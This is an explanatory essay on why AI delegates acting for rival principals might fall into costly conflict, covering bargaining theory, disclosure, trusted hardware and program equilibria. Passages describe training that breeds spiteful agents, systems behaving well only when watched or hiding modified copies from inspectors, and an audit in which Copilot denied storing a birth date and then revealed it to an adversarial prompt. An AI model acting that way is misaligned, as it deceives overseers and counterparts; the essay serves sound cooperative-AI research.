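# Preventing costly conflict between advanced AI systems and the people they act for

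## Why capable AI systems might still fight

People and organisations increasingly let AI systems act for them, for example by trading, negotiating, driving cars and advising military commanders. A *principal* is the person, company or state that such a system acts for, and a *delegate* is a system that bargains or decides for a principal. When delegates of different principals meet, their principals seldom want exactly the same thing. Suppose two mining companies both claim a deposit worth $100 million, and each has its own AI system negotiate. If the systems agree on a split, the companies start digging. If they fail, the companies go to court, each pays $10 million in legal costs, and the winner takes the deposit.

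The lawsuit would be a *costly conflict*, an outcome that is worse for every party than another they could have reached. A war between two states that rely on AI systems for their diplomacy would also be one, with far more at stake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses "conflict" a little more broadly, for any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests in which one party could still do better without another doing worse. The ruin of a shared fishery is a conflict under this definition.

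Political scientists studied costly conflict between states long before anyone asked about AI. Clifton (2020) extended the question to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. Critch and Krueger (2020), concerned with humanity's survival, covered related problems in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Torges (2021) asked what the developers of rival systems would have to agree on in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked when such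 work is worth doing, given that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might learn to avoid conflict without it. The report by Hammond and more than forty co-authors covers conflict as one of several risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

### The deal that should exist

Costly conflict is puzzling because fighting destroys value that the parties could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave this puzzle its standard form. Suppose two companies dispute an asset worth 100, a lawsuit would cost each of them 10, and company A would win with probability 0.6. The lawsuit is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to company B. Both would do better with any split that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30, so A could get anything between 50 and 70.

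These splits make up the *bargaining range*. It is 20 wide because a deal saves both sides' costs, which add up to 20. In general, if the prize is scaled to 1, A has a chance *p* of winning, and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The same arithmetic applies to wars as well as lawsuits.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he considers especially strong. First, there is some true probability that A would win. The parties may disagree about it, and their disagreement can keep them from seeing which settlements both would prefer to fighting, but if they are rational they know that such settlements exist. Second, neither party is risk-seeking, meaning that neither would prefer an even chance of the whole prize to a certain half. Third, the prize is divisible.

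A prize that can't be divided seems to make a peaceful bargain harder. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody suggested that the candidates alternate. Fearon answers that the parties can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. In Clifton's 2020 agenda, machines that both trust a simulator of the war can award the whole prize to the winner of one simulated war. With the numbers above, this is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while fighting is worth 50 and 30. But the loser may still prefer to fight rather than honour the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are not a separate explanation of war, and that the problem is the parties' inability to make a binding promise.

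Fearon argues that much of the older writing on war fails this test. It gives reasons why a leader might find fighting attractive, or points out that no world government forbids it, but it doesn't show what kept the parties from a deal inside the range, which an explanation has to do.

### Three small games

Game theorists describe such failures with tables. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first. The payoffs for the first two games below come from Clifton's agenda.

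In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2 each. Mutual defection is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation would give each player −1, so moving to it would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The players can see this improvement but cannot reach it, because each would be tempted to defect from mutual cooperation. Scholars of international politics have long modelled arms races this way.

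Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other:

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This game has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which they dare. In a third, each driver randomly dares one time in ten, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. The drivers can also crash outside any equilibrium if each is confident that the other will swerve.

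In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend a concert together but differ over which. With illustrative payoffs:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once the friends have agreed on a concert, neither gains by breaking the agreement. The difficulty is reaching one. If they choose independently, in the random equilibrium each picks their own favourite three times in five. They then end up at different concerts 52% of the time and average 1.2 points each, less than either would get if they went together to the concert that friend likes less.

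### What keeps rational parties from the deal

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni build their list of causes on Fearon's. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, sets it out in full.

The first reason is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength, resolve or what it would lose in a fight, and the other side does not. If side A thinks side B is likely enough to give in, A does better on average by making a steep demand, even though this sometimes leads to a fight that both regret. For private information to cause a fight, something must also stop B from showing its strength or stop A from believing what it sees. Otherwise, B could avoid the fight by showing A how strong it is.

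Parties may also be unable to make a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that blocks the cars behind it while it waits for a parking space. It would let them pass if they could credibly promise not to take the space, but they have no way to do so. Similarly, a state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may attack now because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use that strength against it later.

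Fearon left out one cause of conflict, miscoordination. He assumed that the parties settle on an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton assumes only that each party does the best it can given its own beliefs, and two parties can do that and still both refuse to swerve in a game of Chicken. Each side's best guess may be to commit to a narrow set of acceptable terms, and the two sets may not overlap.

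AI systems can clash even when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on rules that have them pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters chose conflicting rules on purpose and used models that are now old, so the figures are not an estimate of how often real systems would fail. But the experiment does show that two systems can block the road together even when each follows a sensible rule.

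The last cause is what the parties want. If one of them likes fighting, or likes the other's losses, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting.

Clifton thinks the list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases, for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the action with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. The argument is informal and works by elimination. An earlier theorem shows that if players know everything relevant, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can randomise together, then any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. So if players who know everything relevant still have only wasteful equilibria, they must be unable to make such commitments or, when the prize is indivisible, to draw lots for it. Secrets can also cause waste in equilibrium, but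 only if the players cannot or will not disclose them.

That leaves situations where a good equilibrium exists but the players fail to reach it. They may both settle on a bad one, which Clifton considers unlikely. They may aim at different good ones, as in the game of Chicken. Or one player may refuse every cooperative strategy for fear that the other punishes cooperators. The assumptions permit this last case, but Clifton finds it hard to take seriously.

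*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. Many disputes end peacefully even though the parties keep secrets and can't make credible promises, so which disputes turn violent is partly chance. Clifton's list has the same problem, which makes it better for classifying conflicts than for predicting them. The list also assumes that agents maximise something. The 2020 agenda warned that systems with humans in the loop, or systems produced by opaque training, may instead follow a mix of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well.

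An earlier list by the Center on Long-Term Risk had a separate entry for noise, where misleading sensor readings cause one side to punish an offence that never happened. The standard example is a false alarm of a nuclear launch. The later list has no such entry. Noise presumably now falls under private information, since each side knows its own actions and can only infer the other's. Designers of early-warning systems would still benefit from treating it separately.

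Advanced AI systems may be much better than governments at removing some of these causes of conflict. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why they might fight anyway. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system in a close race may not risk the delay. Systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves. And some dispositions may be too complex to verify without a simulation that would take an infeasible amount of computation. Miscoordination is even harder to prevent, because systems that are perfectly honest and always keep their promises can still not know what their counterparts are about to commit to.

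### Preferences that favour conflict

An agent with either of two extreme preferences loses nothing by fighting. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its aim were to minimise another agent's success. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. When two unforgiving agents want different settlements, they behave as though they had made irreversible and incompatible threats, although neither chose to make any.

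Clifton considers these extremes unlikely on their face. Milder spite matters more, because it narrows the bargaining range and so makes the other causes of conflict more likely to do harm. In the example of the mining companies, if each delegate subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *s* of what the other side gets, the range runs from (50 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*) to (70 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*). Without spite, that is 50 to 70. When *s* is one half, it is about 57 to 63, a third of its former width. When *s* is 1, each side dislikes the other's gain as much as it likes its own, so the range closes to the single point 60 and neither side gains from a deal.

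A taste for risk can also rule out a settlement. If A values a share *x* at *x*²/100, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole, it needs more than 70.7 to give up its chance in court. B will not offer more than 70, so no split is acceptable to both. Fearon compares leaders with such tastes to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, since they tend to gamble away their states. AI systems have not had to survive in this way, so his reason for doubt does not apply to them.

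Training could produce a spiteful AI system even though nobody would ask for one. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. An agent trained to get a high score avoids this move. But if the developer keeps whichever agent finishes ahead, the move helps the agent that makes it by turning a tie into a 9–7 win. Over many rounds, this selection favours agents that do harm at their own expense. Rewarding an agent for its margin over a single opponent is equivalent to setting *s* to 1.

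Crude spite helps an agent mainly in duels and small groups. In a pool of ten, an agent that accepts a loss to inflict a larger one on another ends up ahead of its victim but behind the eight bystanders. Evolutionary theorists have described other ways harmful preferences can arise, and the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks some training regimes might reproduce them. Agents may come to value punishing those who depart from an outcome they favour, or harming others to show that they will accept losses to win a dispute. Groups whose members attack outsiders may also outcompete other groups.

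AI systems might also learn to fight from human data. People in negotiations often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, even when this isn't true. A system that learns the wishes of the person it acts for from their behaviour could mistake this error for a wish to harm the other side, and act on it.

This argument rests on biological models and analogy. Clifton writes only that comparable pressures *could* appear in AI training, and it is an empirical question whether spite learned in a training tournament would carry over to a real negotiation. Developers can still take a fairly easy precaution by looking for training environments that reward relative standing and changing them where they can do so without making the system less capable. Hammond and colleagues add that changes to the human-written training data might reduce vengefulness and the habit of treating every dispute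 as a contest with one winner.

### Why loyal delegates are not enough

Most work on AI safety concerns alignment, which here means making a system try to do what its own principal wants. Failures of alignment can bring an AI system into conflict with the people it acts for, but that is a separate problem. Successful alignment would help reduce spite that no principal asked for, but it would not remove the other causes of conflict.

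Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to argue that capable AI systems might fight even if they are aligned with human values. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so both were loosely aligned with human values. Yet they came to the brink of a war so terrible that each would probably have preferred complete surrender. Torges adds that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a better course of events.

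The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis supports less than it seems to. The crisis ended in a bargain that both leaders preferred to war. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, while the United States pledged not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The episode is therefore evidence of danger, but also evidence that bargaining can work under extreme pressure. Slow messages and poor information caused some of the danger, and better machines might have reduced these problems. Governments are also imperfect stand-ins for loyal AI delegates. Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, and such a leader would count as misaligned.

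The argument does not depend on this history. Two perfectly loyal delegates who face the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and cannot make binding promises will both defect, because defecting serves each one's principal. In a game of Chicken, they may crash. Loyalty determines whose payoffs a delegate pursues, but it does not change the payoffs. It would remove the conflict of interest only if the principals wanted the same thing, and even then the two driving models could still block the ambulance. Torges expects the risk to be greatest between systems that different developers train separately, because such systems may learn different ideas of what offer is acceptable.

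The Center on Long-Term Risk argues for studying cooperation between AI systems now, rather than leaving the problem to the first capable systems once they are aligned. It grants that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, because cooperation is useful, and that people with trustworthy AI assistants will be better placed to study the problem than people are now. But alignment may fail at the outset, capabilities may jump too quickly for a sequence of helpful assistants, competition may leave no time to think, and the first aligned systems will have to bargain with one another over the design of their successors. The last reason is the hardest to set aside because it applies even if alignment succeeds, since those systems would need to be good enough at bargaining before any successor could help them.

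## Hidden information and how it could be disclosed safely

A party that doesn't know how strong its rival is may find a fight worth risking. In the earlier example, two companies dispute an asset worth 100, and A would win a lawsuit with probability 0.6 and pay 10 in costs. Suppose A doesn't know B's legal costs. With probability *q*, B is tough and would pay only 5, perhaps because it employs its own lawyers. Otherwise B is weak and would pay 30. Going to court is worth 40 − 5 = 35 to a tough B and 40 − 30 = 10 to a weak one.

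A makes one final offer, and B accepts anything at least as good as going to court. If A offers 35, both kinds of B accept and A keeps 65. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a tough B goes to court, which is worth 50 to A. If B is tough with probability *q*, the low offer brings A an average of 90(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 90 − 40*q*. This is more than 65 when *q* is below 0.625, so in that case A offers 10 and risks going to court.

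With *q* at 0.3, for instance, the low offer is worth 78 to A, and three times in ten it leads to a lawsuit that costs the companies a total of 15. A will regret each lawsuit, because a tough B would have settled for 35, but A made no mistake given what it knew. Political scientists call this the risk-reward trade-off, and it works the same way for a state deciding how much territory to demand. The exact threshold depends on the model, and small changes to the timing of offers and counter-offers can produce equilibria without the trade-off.

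B can't solve the problem by telling A that it is tough. If A believed the claim, a weak B would make it too and get 35 instead of 10. Both kinds of B therefore make the same claim, and A learns nothing from it.

### Proof and the meaning of silence

Parties can back their claims with proof, which is harder to fake than talk. B could open its accounts, a state could admit weapons inspectors, and an AI system could expose its code. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that parties who can prove what they know will end up revealing all of it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

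Suppose three sellers own machines worth 90, 60 and 30, and each can prove their machine's value at no cost. A buyer who sees no proof pays the average value of the machines that might be on offer.

1. If all three sellers stay silent, the buyer pays 60. The owner of the best machine therefore proves its value and gets 90.
2. The buyer now knows that a silent seller has one of the other two machines, and pays 45. The owner of the machine worth 60 does better by proving its value.
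3. Only the owner of the worst machine is left, so silence gives the machine away and the buyer pays 30.

Clifton applies the argument to conflict. The strongest parties prove their strength because weaker opponents will then give in. The next-strongest do the same, because they can no longer be mistaken for the strongest and silence would make them look weaker than they are. This continues down the line until A no longer has to gamble on how strong its opponent is.

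Unravelling is less certain when the informed side gains little from revealing its information. In the lawsuit, a tough B that opens its accounts gets an offer of 35, which is what going to court was worth to it, so it has no positive reason to disclose unless A leaves it part of the savings from avoiding court. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games in which an informed party does not prefer full disclosure to disclosing nothing. These games can have many equilibria, and in some of them the informed party does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

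A party may also stay silent because it has no evidence to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then say nothing and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. Similarly, a rival may be unable to distinguish an AI system that hides its weakness from one that cannot prove its strength.

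### When disclosure does harm

A more serious obstacle arises when the proof also exposes a weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a case in which a strong country can prove its strength but still prefers war. Country A does not know whether country B's army is strong. B also has a vulnerable site in one of two places. A would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it will not attack on a guess. Inspectors who assess B's army would also learn where the site is.

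Suppose war is worth 35 to a strong B, and a successful surprise attack would leave B 8 worse off. If B admits inspectors, A offers it 35 and then attacks the site anyway, which leaves B with 27. B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

Unravelling would work again if B could show its army without showing the site. This kind of separation may be difficult for AI systems because a neural network may have no cleanly separated modules. A system that shares its parameters to prove it is willing to fight may therefore also show a rival how to exploit it.

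Parties can fail to disclose useful information even when there is no weak point to expose. Suppose two firms bid for a contract, the higher bidder wins, and both must pay what they bid. Each firm privately knows its own valuation of the contract, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and a firm that values the contract at *s* bids *s*²/2 and expects to gain *s*²/2. If the firms could exchange valuations and commit to letting the one with the higher valuation win with a tiny bid, each could expect to gain almost *s*², nearly twice as much.

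An AI adviser can do harm simply by being well informed. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that an AI system that knows the facts and shares a defender's goal can still leave the defender worse off. In one of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker chooses how hard to strike. The defender's payoff comes first:

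| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay away** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |

Without the AI system, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2. If an AI system knows how strong the defender is and can prove it publicly, it does so when the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. Unravelling therefore shows the attacker how strong the defender is in every case, but it lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

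Private advice can backfire too. In another game from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender can guess which of two situations it is in or decline to guess. Without advice it declines, and the attacker's best response leaves it with a payoff of 3. If a system privately tells the defender the answer, the defender always guesses correctly. Knowing that the adviser exists is enough for the attacker to anticipate this and switch to a different move, which lowers the defender's payoff to 2.

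These proofs show that such games exist but don't show that they are common. In both games, the defender would regain its higher payoff if the AI system could bind itself in advance to say nothing. Without that ability, the system always has a reason to speak once it has seen the facts.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

A party can control when information comes out by committing to silence, but a *conditional commitment*, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to, allows finer control. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies this idea to private information. B discloses what it knows only if A has already committed to acceptable terms and to not using anything else it learns against B.

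In the lawsuit, A could commit to offer 36 if the files show that B is tough and 11 if they show that B is weak. B could commit to open its files if A has made this commitment, and to go to court otherwise. When *q* is 0.3, A gets 0.3 × 64 + 0.7 × 89 = 81.5 on average, compared with 78 from the gamble. Each kind of B gets one point more than before, and nobody goes to court.

In the general model, each player first learns its private information. All players then submit a commitment device at the same time. Each device contains a rule for whom to disclose to and a rule for how to act, and both can depend on the other players' devices. Players disclose information only after the devices are fixed, and then they act. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, each device discloses to every player who submitted the expected device, and carries out the agreed plan if everyone did.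 If one player submits something else, the others still share information among themselves but withhold it from the deviator, and they act to keep the deviator's payoff as low as they can.

The main result is a *folk theorem*, which in game theory is a proof that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. These outcomes include every feasible one that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect under such punishment. Every efficient outcome that meets this minimum can therefore occur in equilibrium.

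An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covered players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove what they know. The outcomes they reach must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that nobody would gain by lying about their information. The lawsuit deal isn't, because a weak B would gain 25 by pretending to be tough. In some bargaining problems, no outcome is both efficient and incentive compatible. Being able to prove what they know removes the need for incentive compatibility, so it can make an efficient deal possible when commitments alone can't.

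The theorem needs strong assumptions. Players cannot fake a disclosure, their commitments are binding, and each player's commitment device can respond to the others'. The players also share a trusted source of randomness and start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is. They do not need a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the model as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems met at the time. The theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, so players who aim for different equilibria can still end up in conflict.

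The devices in the proof cooperate only with the exact devices they were designed to work with, so two well-meaning parties with slightly different designs would punish each other. Computer programs that can run one another, which the next section covers, are more flexible. But if each program discloses only after checking whether the other would disclose, the checks loop endlessly. DiGiovanni and Clifton break the loop by giving their program a small probability *ε* of disclosing and cooperating without checking. Otherwise, it simulates the other programs, discloses to those that would disclose in return and keep to the plan, and punishes the others.

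The programs use a shared random signal so that they all skip the check at the same level of simulation. The depth of that level is hidden from them because a program that could detect it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real interaction.

Skipping the check makes it possible to gain a little by cheating. The average gain is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when *ε* is 1%. A smaller *ε* lowers this limit but makes the simulations run deeper. They are guaranteed to stop once two levels in a row skip the check, which takes roughly 10,000 levels on average when *ε* is 1%.

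### Inspecting and then forgetting

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a practical version in which each AI system puts a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and send out only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send anything more, the box deletes its contents.

Hardware that resembles such a box already exists. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a processor whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. It can also produce an *attestation*, a cryptographic certificate that identifies the program running inside.

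*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this hardware to sell inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description can take the idea without paying. Instead, the inventor's AI agent describes the invention to the investor's agent inside the sealed environment. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the payment and the invention together. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. An inventor who fears theft keeps it secret and gets 40. With perfectly secure hardware and loyal agents, the inventor discloses everything and sells for 70, which leaves the investor 30.

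Cryptographers can already prove one fact about a secret without revealing the rest, but Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with relying on this. First, a buyer may not know which facts to ask about. Someone who wants a forklift could get proof that an item lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel when the item is actually an elephant. Second, the proven fact may itself be valuable. During the Second World War, proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without technical details. A state that wanted to prove it had a new weapon would have the same problem.

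*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) extends the idea to war, using an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that the person has taken it. Each of two hostile countries sends a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither country can use the other's secrets in an attack. People can't do this, but AI agents in sealed hardware might be able to. Some information would still leak, because the terms of a deal reveal something about the parties. In the lawsuit, A's owners can infer from an offer of 36 that B is tough, so the method hides B's weak point better than it hides B's strength.

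An agent may also want to forget for its own benefit. In another example from Schlegel and Sun, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. If the shop will remember a purchase and raise its price, the customer is wary of buying on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. If it visibly forgets the customer overnight, it earns 0.5.

The safety of sealed hardware depends on its makers and operators. Researchers have broken into several designs, for example by measuring how long memory operations take. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has a chance *p* of exposing the theft and the penalty is *C*, the secret is safe up to a value of *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times *C*. With three providers and a 30% chance each, that is about 5.7 times the penalty.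 This could protect many commercial secrets, but not the location of a country's nuclear submarines, because no fine on a hardware company comes close to what that secret is worth to an enemy.

The agents must also recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to sell inventions, varied the evidence that the environment was secure, and scored how much each model revealed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the environment as unsealed and 0.45 when it merely claimed it was sealed. A valid attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. Every model revealed less after a failed attestation, but reactions to a valid one varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o reduced its disclosure by 71%.

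The attestations in this experiment were simulated, the scoring treats disclosure as a sign of trust, and developers have since released stronger models. The large effect of an unsupported claim is still worrying, because a dishonest rival could make the same claim. Bottazzi and Park had earlier given AI players of the board game Diplomacy a confidential channel of this kind and expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

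Ordinary deletion does not prove that an AI system has forgotten something. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports an audit of five commercial AI agents. After the auditors deleted the chat history but left long-term memory on, ChatGPT and Copilot still held facts about users that did not appear in the memory users could see. Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when the auditors asked directly, then disclosed it in response to an adversarial prompt. A rival should therefore not accept an empty memory page as proof of forgetting. The audit does not show that the sealed protocols described above fail, because these products don't use them.

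### Knowing that a copy is genuine

All these schemes depend on the inspected system being the one that will act. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that it is difficult to show that shared code governs a system's behaviour. An attestation helps by certifying that a particular program is running on a particular chip, but it cannot certify that this program controls the army. The problem is smaller in a sale, because the sealed environment can hold the payment and the invention itself, while it cannot hold a country's missiles.

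A developer could also open one system to inspection while keeping a stronger or modified version elsewhere, perhaps switched off until some event triggers it. Even full access to the inspected system's parameters would not reveal the other version. A trusted host could vouch for the system and its history, but this would reintroduce the third party that the folk theorem did not need. A treaty could allow inspectors to search a developer's data centres for hidden copies.

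A genuine copy can mislead inspectors too if it behaves well only while they are watching. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that a simulated test works only if the agent can't tell it from real use, which also requires the agent to forget whether it has been in a simulation before. Reading a system's preferences from its parameters would avoid this problem, but inspectors would need to understand those parameters well enough to notice deception.

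Even a modest rate of forgery can bring the gamble back. In the lawsuit, suppose that a fraction *f* of weak Bs can forge files that convincingly show them to be tough. Each successful forgery costs A 25, so with *q* at 0.3 the value of the conditional deal to A falls from 81.5 to 81.5 − 17.5*f*. Once *f* exceeds one fifth, A does better by ignoring the files and gambling on the low offer, which has an expected value of 78. The tough Bs then end up in court again, even though their files are genuine. Clifton warns that partial improvements in disclosure could even make conflict worse, although perfect disclosure would remove this cause of it.

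## Promises that cannot be enforced and programs that can read each other

Two sides that know everything about each other can still end up fighting, because neither can rely on the other's promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example with an indivisible prize worth 10:

| | Fight | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Give way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

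A side that fights while the other gives way takes the whole prize. If both fight, each gets 2. Tossing a coin for the prize would be worth 5 to each side on average, so both would rather do that than fight. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets 0 by giving way and 2 by fighting the winner. The loser therefore fights, and the winner expects this and fights too, so the toss doesn't prevent the conflict.

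The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem. The players would gladly promise to cooperate, but a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs, so each would still gain by breaking it.

The failed coin toss shows why Powell counts indivisible prizes as a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell also argues that hidden information often explains long wars poorly, which is a reason to take broken promises seriously as a separate cause. Companies that distrust each other can sign a contract that a court can enforce, but states have no such court, and neither would AI systems acting for rival states. Promises are even harder to rely on when one side is growing stronger, as the next section explains.

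### What could bind an AI system

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems might bind themselves more firmly than people can. The most direct is readable code, because a rival that can read the program that will decide how a system acts doesn't have to trust the system's promises.

Systems whose code is hard to read might build successors that are easier to trust, such as the jointly built one mentioned earlier, whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Leskelä thinks the first very capable systems could be bad at making commitments, because training may leave them as opaque as human brains. They might later redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others would be more willing to trade with them. But inspecting the successor wouldn't reveal what the original system had secretly changed in the outside world before the redesign.

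A principal could also send a small agent that the other side can audit. It might train this agent for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. Economists have long studied a related idea, in which an owner hires a manager whose incentives differ from the owner's. A manager whose job is to keep a company in the market, regardless of profit, can credibly threaten a price war that the owner would avoid. But somebody has to carry out what the small agent agrees to, and this probably takes a more capable system, which is again hard to inspect.

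If systems can't verify each other, they could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power to do it for them. Leskelä doubts that the gains from trade would always justify the resources required. Relying on reputation takes fewer resources but is less reliable when the stakes keep rising, because a system may keep its small promises so that others trust it with a large one, which it can then break.

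### Programs that compare their code

The most developed theory is about readable code. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. The idea works because a program is both a list of instructions and a text that other programs can read.

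Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit this program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

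*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work earlier than Tennenholtz's, by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. Tennenholtz's contributions include a general theorem that, in any game, programs of this type can sustain any average payoffs the players could get by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Each program plays its part if all the texts match and punishes any player whose text differs.

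Comparing texts also avoids a problem with conditional promises, which can be impossible to keep together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. The copy-checking program doesn't have this problem, because its action depends on the other program's text, not on what that program does.

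The drawback is that the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it, although comments have no effect on what a program does. Two companies using this program would have to agree on every character of their code.

One solution is for each program to run the other and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs of this kind, which respond identically to any two opponents that act the same. The programs avoid an endless loop as the disclosure programs in the previous section do, by sometimes cooperating without checking. If the chance of this is 1% at each level, two programs that otherwise copy what they see will stop after about 100 levels of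 simulation on average. However, a program that always defects can exploit them one time in a hundred.

### A program that looks for a proof

Programs can also reason about each other's code without running it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program called DUPOC, or DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It works as follows:

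1. Read the other program's code.
2. Go through every possible text of up to *k* characters and check whether it is a valid mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with this one.
3. If one of them is, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

DupocBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof of cooperation to find. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided *k* is large enough for it to find a proof. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent will cooperate too, and a sound proof system doesn't prove falsehoods.

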